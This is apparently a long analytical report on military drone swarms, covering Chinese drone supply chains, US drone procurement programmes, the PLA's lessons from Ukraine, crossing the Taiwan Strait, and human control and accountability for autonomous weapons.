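The price gap is similar for electronics. A Chinese flight controller, which keeps a drone stable, and the board that drives the motors cost about $70 together. A pair that meets US procurement rules costs more than $180. Video transmission chips can cost Taiwanese firms up to ten times as much as DJI's Chinese-made chips. Buyers who want to avoid Chinese chips can't always tell whether they have succeeded. In a 2024 US survey of 200 companies, 44% didn't know whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

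Sony makes daylight cameras for drones that meet the American rules, and is moving most of its camera production from China to Thailand. Thermal cameras are harder to replace because their lenses use germanium, another material whose supply China dominates and whose export it restricts.

China used batteries as leverage in December 2024, when it cut off supplies to Skydio, an American drone maker. China is unlikely to run short of them. If an FPV drone's battery holds 0.15 kWh, a million of them hold as much energy as the batteries of 2,500 electric cars with 60 kWh each, and Chinese factories build millions of electric cars a year. Drones need cells that release energy faster than electric cars do, so the two industries can't simply swap batteries, but they share much of their supply chain.

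American restrictions still allow some batteries, motors and frames to come from China if they fall outside the communications regulator's rules, according to guidance from UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division.

### How civilian industry supplies the PLA

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to develop civilian and military technology together, so that the armed forces can use what private industry makes. In *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) argue that the policy would let China deploy drones on an unprecedented scale, and that China's manufacturing capacity would be a huge advantage in a long war.

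The fastest way for China to get drones is to buy finished products. About a dozen commercial drones played the enemy in the PLA's August drill, which shows that off-the-shelf machines already have some military use. Agricultural drones are another source, since they can lift heavy loads and work in bad weather. China had an estimated 251,000 of them in 2024. Ukrainian engineers based their night bombers on drones of this kind.

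Liangping, a district of Chongqing, is also trying to use the city's car and motorcycle industry to make drones, according to *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews. "We are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production," said Huang Jun, a district official. Officials expect shared suppliers to lower costs and speed up production. These claims come from a local government promoting its own district, so they are better evidence of its policy than of how many drones it produces.

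In a war, the state could also take over drones that companies already operate. In *The Air-Land Littoral* (2026), US Army analyst Dorsel Boyer expects China's "low-altitude economy", its programme for delivery drones, air taxis and other low-flying aircraft, to become an "Aerial Militia". The model is the maritime militia, fishing boats that China subsidises to watch and harass foreign ships. Delivery drones could carry supplies or act as sensors, and the state could control them through the traffic system that already tracks them.

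Boyer's forecast of a militia runs to 2040 and assumes steady government funding and steady progress in batteries. A company's delivery drones have their own software, charging points and staff, and the PLA would have to practise with all of these before relying on the drones.

The Chinese military can acquire technology from civilian drones without acquiring the drones themselves. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of September 2026 treats China's civilian drone firms and laboratories as a guide to what the PLA may get next. It points to work on data links, protection against false navigation signals, stealth coatings and, above all, batteries. It also describes China's large lead over all other countries in battery production, which is hard to dispute. But the study describes "potential" routes into the military, and a promising coating or battery in a laboratory may never reach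 a PLA drone.

### What takes longer to supply

Range is the most obvious limit on converted civilian drones. FPV drones usually strike 5 to 20 km away, or more than 40 km with radio relays, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute discusses a May 2026 paper on lithium-sulphur batteries, which could store much more energy for the same weight. If such a battery doubled a drone's range from 20 to 40 km, the drone would still need a ship or larger aircraft to carry it part of the way across. Crossing the strait unaided would require a different design, with wings and usually an engine. The PLA has long-range drones of this kind, including the WZ-7 and the BZK-005. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training and modernisation command, expects them to search for American and Taiwanese ships and missile batteries. But they are large reconnaissance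 aircraft, and a factory that makes camera drones could not quickly switch to building them.

Camera-drone factories don't make warheads. The low prices quoted for FPV drones often exclude the explosive, labour, goggles and control station. To arm a million drones with 1.5 kg of explosive each, the PLA would need 1,500 tonnes of explosive and a million reliable fuzes.

Civilian radios are a weakness in war. DJI sold a device that revealed where a drone's operator was, and soldiers had to alter the drones' software to hide themselves. The American Teal quadcopters that Ukraine received in 2022 had strongly encrypted links and tougher construction than DJI's comparable model, but they cost $14,800 each, about three times as much. Some of that difference came from making the drone fit for war, and some from making it outside China.

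Onboard computing matters most for swarms. Flight controllers use older chips, which China can make in quantity, but recognising targets and coordinating with other drones takes more computing power. The two pursuers in Li and colleagues' outdoor chase each carried a compact PC, which would probably cost about as much as a whole cheap FPV drone. Cheaper processors can do simpler work, such as following a target that a person has already chosen, but in late 2025 Tollast found this ability in only a small percentage of the tactical drones used in Ukraine. A million ordinary FPV drones therefore could not all operate as members of a swarm.

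Using drones in large numbers would take a lot of people. If the PLA saved up a year's production of a million drones and used them all in one month, it would launch about 33,000 a day, which would require 3,300 crews launching ten a day each. FPV flying takes considerable training, and a British Army officer told Tollast that accidents and equipment failures can be common. Swarm software is attractive partly because it would reduce the number of pilots needed.

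Stockpiled drones can also become obsolete quickly. Chinese drone companies were already working on 90-day design cycles a decade ago, and a drone built for last year's radio frequencies may be useless against current jammers. The PLA might do better to keep factories ready to build drones than to stockpile them.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative, its main response to China's advantage in numbers. It was supposed to field thousands of affordable uncrewed systems within two years. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025).

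Some of the systems the Pentagon chose were also unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, according to Responsible Statecraft, which drew on the Journal's reporting. Some were unfinished or only a concept when the Pentagon selected them. It also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. CETC admits to a similar problem with mixed swarms, so although Chinese industry has an advantage in making drones, it has not worked out how to use different types together.

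Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. The group started with $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. According to Puresource News, only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a separate spending bill.

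The full request would pay for 1.56 million drones like LUCAS at $35,000 each, but it also has to cover much else. American industry could not build nearly that many soon. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*, existing US and European producers can't make highly capable drones even in the thousands.

Smaller drones come under a separate programme, Drone Dominance, which began in December 2025 with a planned $1 billion. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones, and the best performers get the largest orders. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports orders for about 30,000 drones after the first trial and plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second. The target is over 200,000 by 2027.

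The drones improved quickly. In the first trial, only 24% flew 10 km. In the second, all 11 models that the operators tested at long distance reached 15 km. Deliveries grew more slowly. By June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026).

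The drones in the Pentagon's programme are also expensive by Chinese standards. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the California company Neros won orders for 14,000 drones and has earned roughly $100 million in orders. If both figures cover the same drones, each costs about $7,000. That price may include control equipment, and the Neros model can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, which most $500 drones can't do. Even so, the programme's budget works out at about $5,000 per drone, ten times the price of a basic FPV drone with Chinese parts.

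LUCAS is the clearest sign of progress with larger drones. Central Command announced its first squadron of LUCAS drones in the Middle East in December 2025. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a Pentagon press release, reports that the command received over 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026. That is more than Replicator seems to have delivered in two years. If all were LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, they cost about $46 million, or 6% of the $782 million the Pentagon spent on these deliveries.

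### A $3 million missile and a $5,000 drone

Boyer warns that shooting down $5,000 commercial drones with $3 million Patriot missiles will exhaust the defender. At those prices, the defender spends $600 for every dollar the attacker spends.

The comparison assumes that every drone gets close enough to shoot at and that one missile is enough. A more general version is

R = f × k × p / c

where c is the price of a drone, f is the share of drones that get through to the defences, k is the number of interceptors fired at each, and p is the price of an interceptor. R is what the defender spends for every dollar of the attacker's.

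The table also includes a cheap interceptor drone. Its price comes from the US Army's 2026 budget, which lists a set of six small FPV drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone.

| Attacking drone | Share that get through | Defence against each | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100% | One Patriot missile | 600 |
| $5,000 | 30% | One Patriot missile | 180 |
| $35,000 | 100% | One Patriot missile | 86 |
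| $5,000 | 30% | Two interceptor drones | 0.7 |
| $35,000 | 100% | Two interceptor drones | 0.3 |

The 30% comes from a typical success rate for FPV attacks in Ukraine. Some drones that get through still miss, so the share that gets through is probably higher. The Army's drones are not purpose-built interceptors and might not catch a fast attacker, though soldiers in Ukraine have used FPV drones against fixed-wing aircraft. The prices leave out radars and crews, which a defender needs in either case.

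The third row is more realistic than the first, because a small quadcopter will rarely get near a Patriot battery, but the rate of exchange is still terrible for the defender. The last two rows suggest that the attacker's advantage depends mostly on the defender's choice of weapon. Their ratios also depend on k staying low. If the interceptors don't coordinate their targets and five of them chase the same drone, the fourth row rises from 0.7 to 1.7 and the attacker is ahead again. Beihang's hawk research is meant to solve this problem.

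A defender also has to consider what the drone might hit. If a drone has a 10% chance of destroying a $50 million radar, the expected loss is $5 million, so firing a $3 million missile is sensible. But the supply of missiles is limited. Lockheed Martin delivered roughly 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. At one missile each, shooting down 600 drones that cost $3 million altogether would use up a year's production.

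The Pentagon seems to have drawn the same conclusion. More than 24,000 of the roughly 25,000 systems it sent to Central Command in 2026 were for stopping drones.

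## What is the Chinese military learning from Ukraine?

Chinese military writers have taken four main lessons about drones from the war in Ukraine: build cheap ones in large numbers, redesign them quickly, wear out the enemy's air defences, and use autonomy to get round jamming. The PLA has put some lessons about defence into practice within months. Its ideas about attack still centre on swarms, which have played only a small part in the fighting so far.

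### The lessons in Chinese sources

Chinese analysts call the war in Ukraine a "living textbook" and 2024 the "first year of global drone warfare", according to *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies began using drones in numbers that changed how they fought. Chinese analysts have since studied what mass production costs and how industry could achieve it.

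The PLA is still debating whether the main advantage of drones is that they are cheap. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes several commentaries that *PLA Daily* published on 12 March 2026. One said that uncrewed warfare does not necessarily reduce the material cost of war, and cited the US military's multimillion-dollar drones as evidence. The same newspaper's proposal to win "through quantity" also dates from that month.

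Another of the 12 March commentaries, on rapid redesign, praised Rubikon, Russia's centre for uncrewed technology, for the "cyclical interaction" between frontline units and the people who decide what to develop next. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes such a cycle, in which Russia tests improvised changes to its Geran attack drones in combat, puts the successful ones into production and drops the rest, all within weeks. According to ISW, the *PLA Daily* commentary left out Rubikon's use of cheap, expendable drones, which make so much trial and error affordable.

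The evidence for the lesson about air defences is thinner. Russia mixes drones with cruise and ballistic missiles so that Ukraine has to choose which targets to shoot at and which weapons to use. Geopolitic.ro (2025) lists expendable drones for saturation attacks among the types the PLA wants, but cites no Chinese text. The best evidence is a Reuters report of 27 March 2026, cited by ISW, that China had converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones. A converted J-6 is still the size of a fighter and flies like one, so a defender who sees it on radar can hardly ignore it, even if its main purpose is to make the defender use up a missile.

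The 2026 war with Iran probably reinforced this lesson. Shiv Nadar University's *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* reports that the PLA noticed that defenders fired nearly 80 SM-3 interceptors in 12 days, about a year's production.

A *PLA Daily* article of 25 March 2026 identified jamming as a limit on drones in Ukraine and warned against relying on satellite links to steer them. It argued for autonomy, saying that advances in AI would overcome both problems and let drones fight in swarms. ISW objects that the war has not shown this, because simple FPV drones with human pilots still dominate the battlefield.

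Ukrainian troops have also found a cheaper way to avoid jamming. They use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre as they fly, and the pilot's signals travel through the fibre, where jammers can't reach them. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. They don't need AI, but each one needs its own pilot, so they don't reduce the number of people required.

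### Watching, selling and training

China could have learned most of what it knows about the war from public sources, but it also has other sources. Chinese officers have toured Russia's front line, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. CEPA also cites Ukraine's estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Ukraine's drones depend heavily on Chinese parts too (Russia Matters, *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War*, 2025).

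As a supplier to both armies, China can see which parts they order more of and which they stop ordering. ThePrint suggests that the war also lets China judge how much its commercial drone industry could produce, how fast and at what cost. This information is useful for planning a war economy but reveals much less about tactics, since an order for 10,000 motors doesn't show how a pilot got past a jammer.

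Joint exercises can fill some of that gap. InternetUA's summary of a Telegraph report describes Centre-2026, held in Russia's Chelyabinsk region with more than 47,000 troops from eight countries. Russia's defence ministry said the forces used over 500 drones, including the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. Chinese state media reported that drone swarms passed target information to ground troops. Alessandro Arduino of RUSI said Russia had valuable combat experience and wanted to share it with its partners. It is unclear how much Russian officers passed on, and an exercise attended by eight armies is an unlikely place to share their most valuable methods.

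### Four months to notice, a year or more to act

Lee and Bondar tried to measure how fast China learns. They analysed more than 90 Chinese-language items published between July 2022 and August 2026 in 45 outlets, from the Central Military Commission's newspaper to the journals of missile, shipbuilding and aircraft companies. They also examined five developments: attacks by uncrewed boats, fibre-optic FPV drones, interceptor FPV drones, raids like Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, and the organisation of drone units. For each, they looked for its first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis of it, and the first related PLA training or equipment to appear in public.

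China is studying the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to an assessment reported by the South China Morning Post in October 2026. Chinese analysts usually describe a new tactic within four months, but it generally takes a year or more to appear in training, equipment or unit structure.

The fastest case followed Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched drones from inside Russia against bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised fighting off a drone attack by more than 20 operators. Lee and Bondar inferred the link, as state television did not mention Ukraine when it reported on the exercise, and the brigade might have planned it before the raid. The slowest dated case is the navy's first known exercise against uncrewed boats, which took place in August 2025, 35 months after the first Ukrainian uncrewed boat washed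 ashore near Sevastopol. In April 2026 a group of frigates fired live ammunition at such boats.

These dates show when the PLA made something public, and it may have started training earlier. But if Russia changed a drone every six weeks, a PLA unit that took a year to respond would be training against a model eight or nine versions out of date.

Lee and Bondar's study looks more favourable to the PLA than ISW's, but the two partly cover different subjects. Lee and Bondar found that many Chinese authors studied the war from the defender's point of view, and that lessons about defence led to new equipment fastest. China has since displayed lasers, microwave weapons and combined gun and missile systems for shooting down drones. ISW looked mainly at how the PLA intends to use its own drones, and found that its investment before 2022 in swarms and large, sophisticated aircraft still influenced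 what it noticed in the war.

In November 2026, The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* reported that PLA brigades were experimenting with counter-drone measures, but analysts warned that duplicated efforts could hold back progress. The PLA set up a department of uncrewed and intelligent engineering at its Army Engineering University on 30 September, and this might help to spread effective measures.

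The bigger limitation is that the PLA is not in combat itself. Ukrainian units discover within days, often through heavy losses, that an idea is bad, but a Chinese brigade may be marked well for the same idea in an exercise. Chinese officers call their lack of combat experience "peace disease", and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

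### Delta and the officers who have to ask

Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, puts sightings from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared map, so a unit can strike a target it didn't find itself. On 2 November 2026 *PLA Daily* published an article about it by Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute. They explained that Ukrainian troops can strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote, as quoted in DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

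Suppose a drone spots a supply truck travelling at 50 km/h, and a strike needs approval at three levels of command. If each level takes two minutes, the truck will have gone 5 km by the time the answer arrives. Sharing the map faster doesn't help much if approval causes most of the delay.

The article was one of at least four since 30 July in which the newspaper discussed giving frontline commanders more freedom. The July commentary called mission command the basic mode of operations for dispersed forces. Under mission command, a superior sets the goal and the subordinate chooses the method. On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin criticised armies whose troops had to seek approval "level by level" and missed their chances. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority should grow automatically under sudden threat and shrink afterwards. They added that large headquarters are easy to find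 and destroy, and that a unit which already has authority can keep fighting without a headquarters.

But Shi and Zhao wanted strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command. Xu and Feng published their article on the page about foreign militaries, where they could praise Ukraine's practice without committing the PLA to anything.

American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers make their own decisions, according to DroneXL. A Party committee oversees major decisions inside each PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. ISW also cites Xi Jinping's purges as grounds for doubt, since they give junior officers little reason to act before getting approval. Xi has purged more than 100 senior officials since 2022 and reduced the Central Military Commission, the PLA's top decision-making body, from seven members to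 two, including himself. About 60% of the senior officials purged had made their careers in operations rather than political work.

*PLA Daily* ran four such articles in four months, so the subject is probably not forbidden. The debate suggests that officers recognise the problem, and the Party might accept delegation limited to a set area and time. Autonomous weapons could even look like a solution, since software has no political loyalties and is not supposed to act in unexpected ways on its own initiative. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that *PLA Daily* can keep its long-standing promise about commanders.

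### How Ukraine uses swarms

The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported on 2 September that Ukraine had been attacking Russian positions for much of the previous year with groups of drones that used AI to coordinate. The newspaper called the attacks the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, in passages reprinted in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, the Ukrainian company Swarmer makes the software, and Ukrainian troops first used it to lay mines.

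A typical mission uses three drones. A person marks the area to attack, and a reconnaissance drone finds a route to the Russian position. The other two drones carry explosives. According to The Decoder, the group selects which of them will strike and when, without further human input. Some attacks use large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs along a trench.

One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight. Swarmer had tested it with 25 and was preparing a trial with more than 100, according to Firstpost. These figures come mainly from the officer and from Swarmer, which has a commercial interest in the software.

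Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that a mission needs three people, a planner, a navigator and an operator, where a conventional one would need nine. A mission with three drones therefore still needs one person per drone. If the same three people can manage eight drones, each handles nearly three, which is a real saving but far short of the 200 per soldier claimed on Chinese television. Choosing which of two bombers goes first is also much simpler than matching dozens of defenders to dozens of attackers. Tollast, the RUSI researcher, told the Journal that the Ukrainian groups were not yet fully a swarm but that even limited coordination was an important step.

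Progress since then seems modest. In June 2026, ISW still found no widespread use of AI-enabled swarms in Ukraine or the Middle East. In August, Militarnyi complained in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that people routinely call large Russian Shahed raids swarms. By the definition used here, a hundred drones flying separate programmed routes are a raid rather than a swarm.

On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described the newest official example, a system for cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry says the system helped the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries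 within a month.

The drones spare their pilots the dull part of the flight, which is useful and what a busy army might be expected to automate first. Nothing in the ministry's description requires the drones to divide tasks among themselves. If the PLA is right that swarms come next, Ukraine, the side with the most combat experience, is moving towards them in small steps and still uses human pilots for the difficult part of the flight.

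### Across the Taiwan Strait

The PLA would most likely use any lessons from Ukraine against Taiwan. ISW expects it to send swarms to overwhelm air defences there or at American bases in the region, so that its missiles can get through. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, the PLA relied heavily on drones through several phases of exercises simulating a Taiwan conflict, ending with precision airdrops to support a landing. But Bronk (2025), in *America's Drone Delusion*, argues that the lessons of Ukraine don't apply to a conflict with China, and there are several geographic reasons to take this seriously.

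In Ukraine, a drone pilot can sit in a cellar a few kilometres from the target. The Taiwan Strait is 130 km wide, which is too far for ordinary FPV drones or any practical control cable. Drones on long flights over water are therefore exposed to jamming without the cheap protection a cable provides. This makes the PLA's preference for autonomy more reasonable than the fighting in Ukraine suggests.

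Navigation is also harder over open water. A drone that has lost satellite positioning over farmland can compare fields and roads with a stored map, but the sea has no fixed features to match. If the drone's heading is off by one degree, it will be more than 2 km off course after 130 km. It could correct the error once the coast came into view, if the weather was clear.

Strong north-easterly winds blow down the Taiwan Strait in winter, and typhoons come in summer and autumn. A drone that flies at 30 m/s needs 72 minutes to cross in still air. In a 15 m/s crosswind it has to point partly into the wind, which cuts its speed towards Taiwan to √(30² − 15²), or about 26 m/s, and the crossing takes 83 minutes. Low cloud would also either force the drone down within range of guns or block its cameras' view.

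Ships could carry shorter-range drones closer to Taiwan. According to ISW, a February 2025 article by staff of two PLA universities proposed using ship-launched drone swarms to provide fire support for a landing. The navy's new amphibious ship *Sichuan*, which has a catapult for launching aircraft, began sea trials in November 2025. ISW thinks it will carry large, expensive drones. To launch FPV drones, a ship would have to come within about 20 km of the coast, where Taiwan's anti-ship missiles and mobile artillery could hit it.

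Ukraine's example may worry the PLA most at sea. With almost no navy left, Ukraine used uncrewed boats and missiles to drive Russian warships out of much of the Black Sea. China's fleet would face the same threat in an invasion of Taiwan, which may be why the PLA practises so much against uncrewed boats. According to KVIA, an American television station, Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command wants to turn the same threat on an invasion fleet, by crowding the strait with thousands of aerial, surface and underwater drones.

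Exhausting the defences might work better against Taiwan than it has against Ukraine. Ukraine's allies can send missiles by road and rail from Poland, but Taiwan would depend on ships and aircraft that China might stop. Cheap interceptor drones would ease a shortage of missiles, as long as Taiwan had enough people to fly them. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* quotes Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian organisation that helps train soldiers in drone defence, as saying that nobody can expect to have 700 operators for 700 drones. Shipovich proposes swarms of autonomous interceptors, and Beihang designed its hawks to do the same job.

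### Searching after a rocket barrage

Swarms could also follow an opening barrage of rockets and missiles against radars, runways and other targets whose positions China already knows. The drones would then circle over Taiwan and look for what had survived, especially truck-mounted missile launchers, which a rocket aimed at a fixed point will usually miss.

If each drone flies at 50 m/s and can spot a truck up to 250 m to either side, it can search 90 km² an hour. At that rate, 96 drones, the number CETC says one operator can control, would cover about 8,600 km² in an hour, nearly a quarter of Taiwan. With many radars gone, more of the drones might survive long enough to do this.

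Getting there in time is harder. At 50 m/s, the drones would take 43 minutes to cross the strait. If they took off at the same time as the rockets, a launcher driving away at 50 km/h could be 36 km from where it started by the time they arrived. If they took off earlier, they could alert the defenders. A jet-powered drone flying at 480 km/h, roughly the speed of Russia's newest Gerans, would cross in 16 minutes but have less time to search because its engine uses so much fuel. The Jiutian could carry smaller drones close, if a 16-tonne aircraft could survive near any remaining air defences.

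A truck can also hide in a tunnel, under trees or among other trucks in a city. A launcher can drive back into an area the swarm has already searched. To cover that much ground, the drones also have to spread out. Flying 500 m apart, 96 drones would form a line nearly 48 km long. In the earlier jamming example, moving the neighbour from 100 m to 500 m away would reduce its signal's advantage over the jammer from 400 times to 16. Losing a few adjacent drones could also cut the line in two.

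## Who decides to kill when a swarm attacks?

A swarm sent across the Taiwan Strait to look for missile launchers would find them long after someone ordered it to take off, and perhaps after it had lost radio contact. Whether a person has decided to destroy a particular launcher then depends on the form of human control, meaning a person's practical ability to authorise, supervise and stop the use of force.

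Human control over a swarm's attacks takes three main forms. A person can approve each strike, as the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone does by steering it into the target. A person can supervise, letting the software attack by itself but keeping a veto. Or a person can set limits in advance on what the drones may attack, where and for how long, and leave the rest to them. The Ukrainian missions with Swarmer's software are mostly of the last kind, since a person marks the area and the drones decide which one strikes and when.

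### One second per kill

Five kills in 5.3 seconds leave an average of 1.06 seconds for each. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but needs much longer to work out what a picture shows and judge whether to attack. If each decision took five seconds, one operator would need 25 seconds to approve the hawks' five attacks.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the operator could give approval before the hawks got close. The operator has from the time the attackers are recognised until the last moment when a defender can still take off to stop them. In the earlier example, an attacker 600 m from a base flies at 20 m/s and a defender at 30 m/s. To stop the attacker at least 100 m from the base, the defender must take off within about 22 seconds. If five attackers arrive together, the operator has just over four seconds to decide on each.

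If a radar spots the five at 3 km instead, the operator has about 142 seconds, or a manageable 28 for each. With 50 attackers, the operator again has less than three seconds for each. The number of attackers is therefore a bigger obstacle to individual approval than their speed, though early detection gives the operator more time. Ten operators could share the work, but this would give up much of the saving in people that makes swarms attractive. One operator could also approve a whole formation with one press, but would then be judging only the formation and leaving the individual drones to the software.

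If one person supervises 200 drones and looks at each for a second, they take 200 seconds to return to the same drone. At 20 m/s, it has flown 4 km in the meantime. If a drone makes a mistaken attack that lasts 10 seconds from start to impact, the supervisor has only about a 5% chance of looking at it before impact.

Software could help by showing only the drones that are about to strike, but if 40 reach that point within a minute, the supervisor has 1.5 seconds for each and sees only what the software selects. GCSP (2024), a security policy centre in Geneva, told governments that people defer more to a machine's suggestions the more autonomous it is, and warned that control could become merely "nominal". This has already happened with simpler weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, although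 their crews on the ground could have held fire.

### When the link goes down

An operator also needs a working radio link to veto an attack. Accounts of the 200-drone test leave open the more important question of whether jammed drones could attack as well as search.

Engineers could make permission to strike expire. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack only if it had received a "continue" signal in the past 10 seconds. The operator could then stop the whole swarm by no longer sending the signal, and a drone that lost contact would hold its fire. But an enemy could also stop the swarm's attack by jamming the signal for 10 seconds. PLA writers want autonomy largely to defeat jamming, so a rule like this would remove much of the benefit they hope for.

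A compromise is to let a drone that has lost contact attack only a target that a person chose beforehand. This works well for a bridge but badly for a truck-mounted launcher, because the swarm is there to find launchers that nobody has located yet.

### Limits set in advance

In the third form, people choose a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual one. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, uses the term "target profile" for the conditions under which such a system applies force. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, gives the example of a weapon that hunts radars. People decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon compares the signals it picks up with the library,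 dives on a match, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting.

Drones that use cameras to find trucks have a harder task, and limiting the area they search greatly reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose there are three civilian trucks per square kilometre that look roughly like a missile launcher, and the software mistakes 1% of them for one. In an area of 10 km², a swarm would encounter 30 such trucks and misidentify 0.3 of them on average. In the 8,600 km² that 96 drones could search in an hour, it would encounter 25,800 and misidentify 258, which is more than the number of drones.

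Time matters for the same reason, since a road that was empty at noon may be full of buses at one o'clock. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), therefore says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. It also calls on them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits, including by learning during use.

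Beihang's hawk drones are an easy case by this standard. They defend a small area for a short time, and few civilian objects fly straight at a military base, though a rescue helicopter or one of the defenders' own returning drones might. The attacking pigeon drones are harder to control in this way, because people may live or work near their targets.

### Chinese views of control

Chinese discussions of swarms include the term "effect-based control". This suggests the third form, in which a commander specifies a result and the machines work out how to achieve it. That form would also fit the 200-drone test, in which the soldier set goals and watched a screen, according to DroneXL.

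Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation has found that PLA writers increasingly expect machines to outperform soldiers. If they are right, every human approval makes the force slower and possibly worse, so requiring approval becomes difficult to defend on military grounds. But they are making a forecast about machines that mostly have not fought, and when experts at the PLA's own artillery academy tried DeepSeek, they complained about its target assignments.

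There are doubts inside the PLA about responsibility too. Zhu Qichao, a scholar at the National University of Defence Technology, which ran the 200-drone test, has warned that the "algorithm black box" may become an excuse. If a hawk drone destroyed a medical helicopter, for example, four people could each say, perhaps truthfully, that the mistake arose somewhere else: the engineer who chose the weights in its flocking equation, the engineer who trained its target-recognition software, the officer who drew the area on the map, and the operator who was watching 199 other drones.

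This case is difficult for criminal law because a war crime normally requires intent or at least knowledge, and all four people may have expected the system to work. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, so it may owe compensation even if no court can convict anyone. Governments in the UN talks, including China's, have accepted since 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a principle reprinted in United Nations (2022). That rules out blaming the drone but doesn't settle which person is responsible. A practical step would be to name one officer as responsible for each launch and have the drones record what their sensors detected and what the operator could have done about it.

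The planning tools based on DeepSeek raise a related problem. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes weapons that act on their own identification of a target from software that advises people. A weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once. Bad advice from software causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but a person who trusts the software too much will do so. The method of Fu and colleagues fits neither category neatly, because a language model helps to write the reward that trains the drones.

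China has published no binding rule on how much autonomy a PLA weapon may have or who must approve it. There is also no public information on what a PLA swarm does by default when it loses contact with its operator, what rank of officer can release one, or what error rate its buyers accept. The PLA may have classified rules on these points. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment doesn't cover drones.

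### China's five traits

China's diplomats have been more explicit than its generals. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks, proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits. The last column applies them to a swarm built on the hawk-pigeon game.

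| Trait | China's description | Hawk-pigeon swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes for pigeons with bombs. For hawks, it depends on whether they carry a warhead or a net |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Possibly, if nobody supervises after launch |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the operation once it starts | No, if the drones have a stop command, though jamming could block it |
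| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it selects opposing drones or a particular base |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect | No, in the published versions |

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five traits, and the swarm lacks at least two of them. A single stop command would put a weapon outside the ban, even if it had the other four traits. No sensible army would want a weapon with all five, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The fourth trait adds little, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal.

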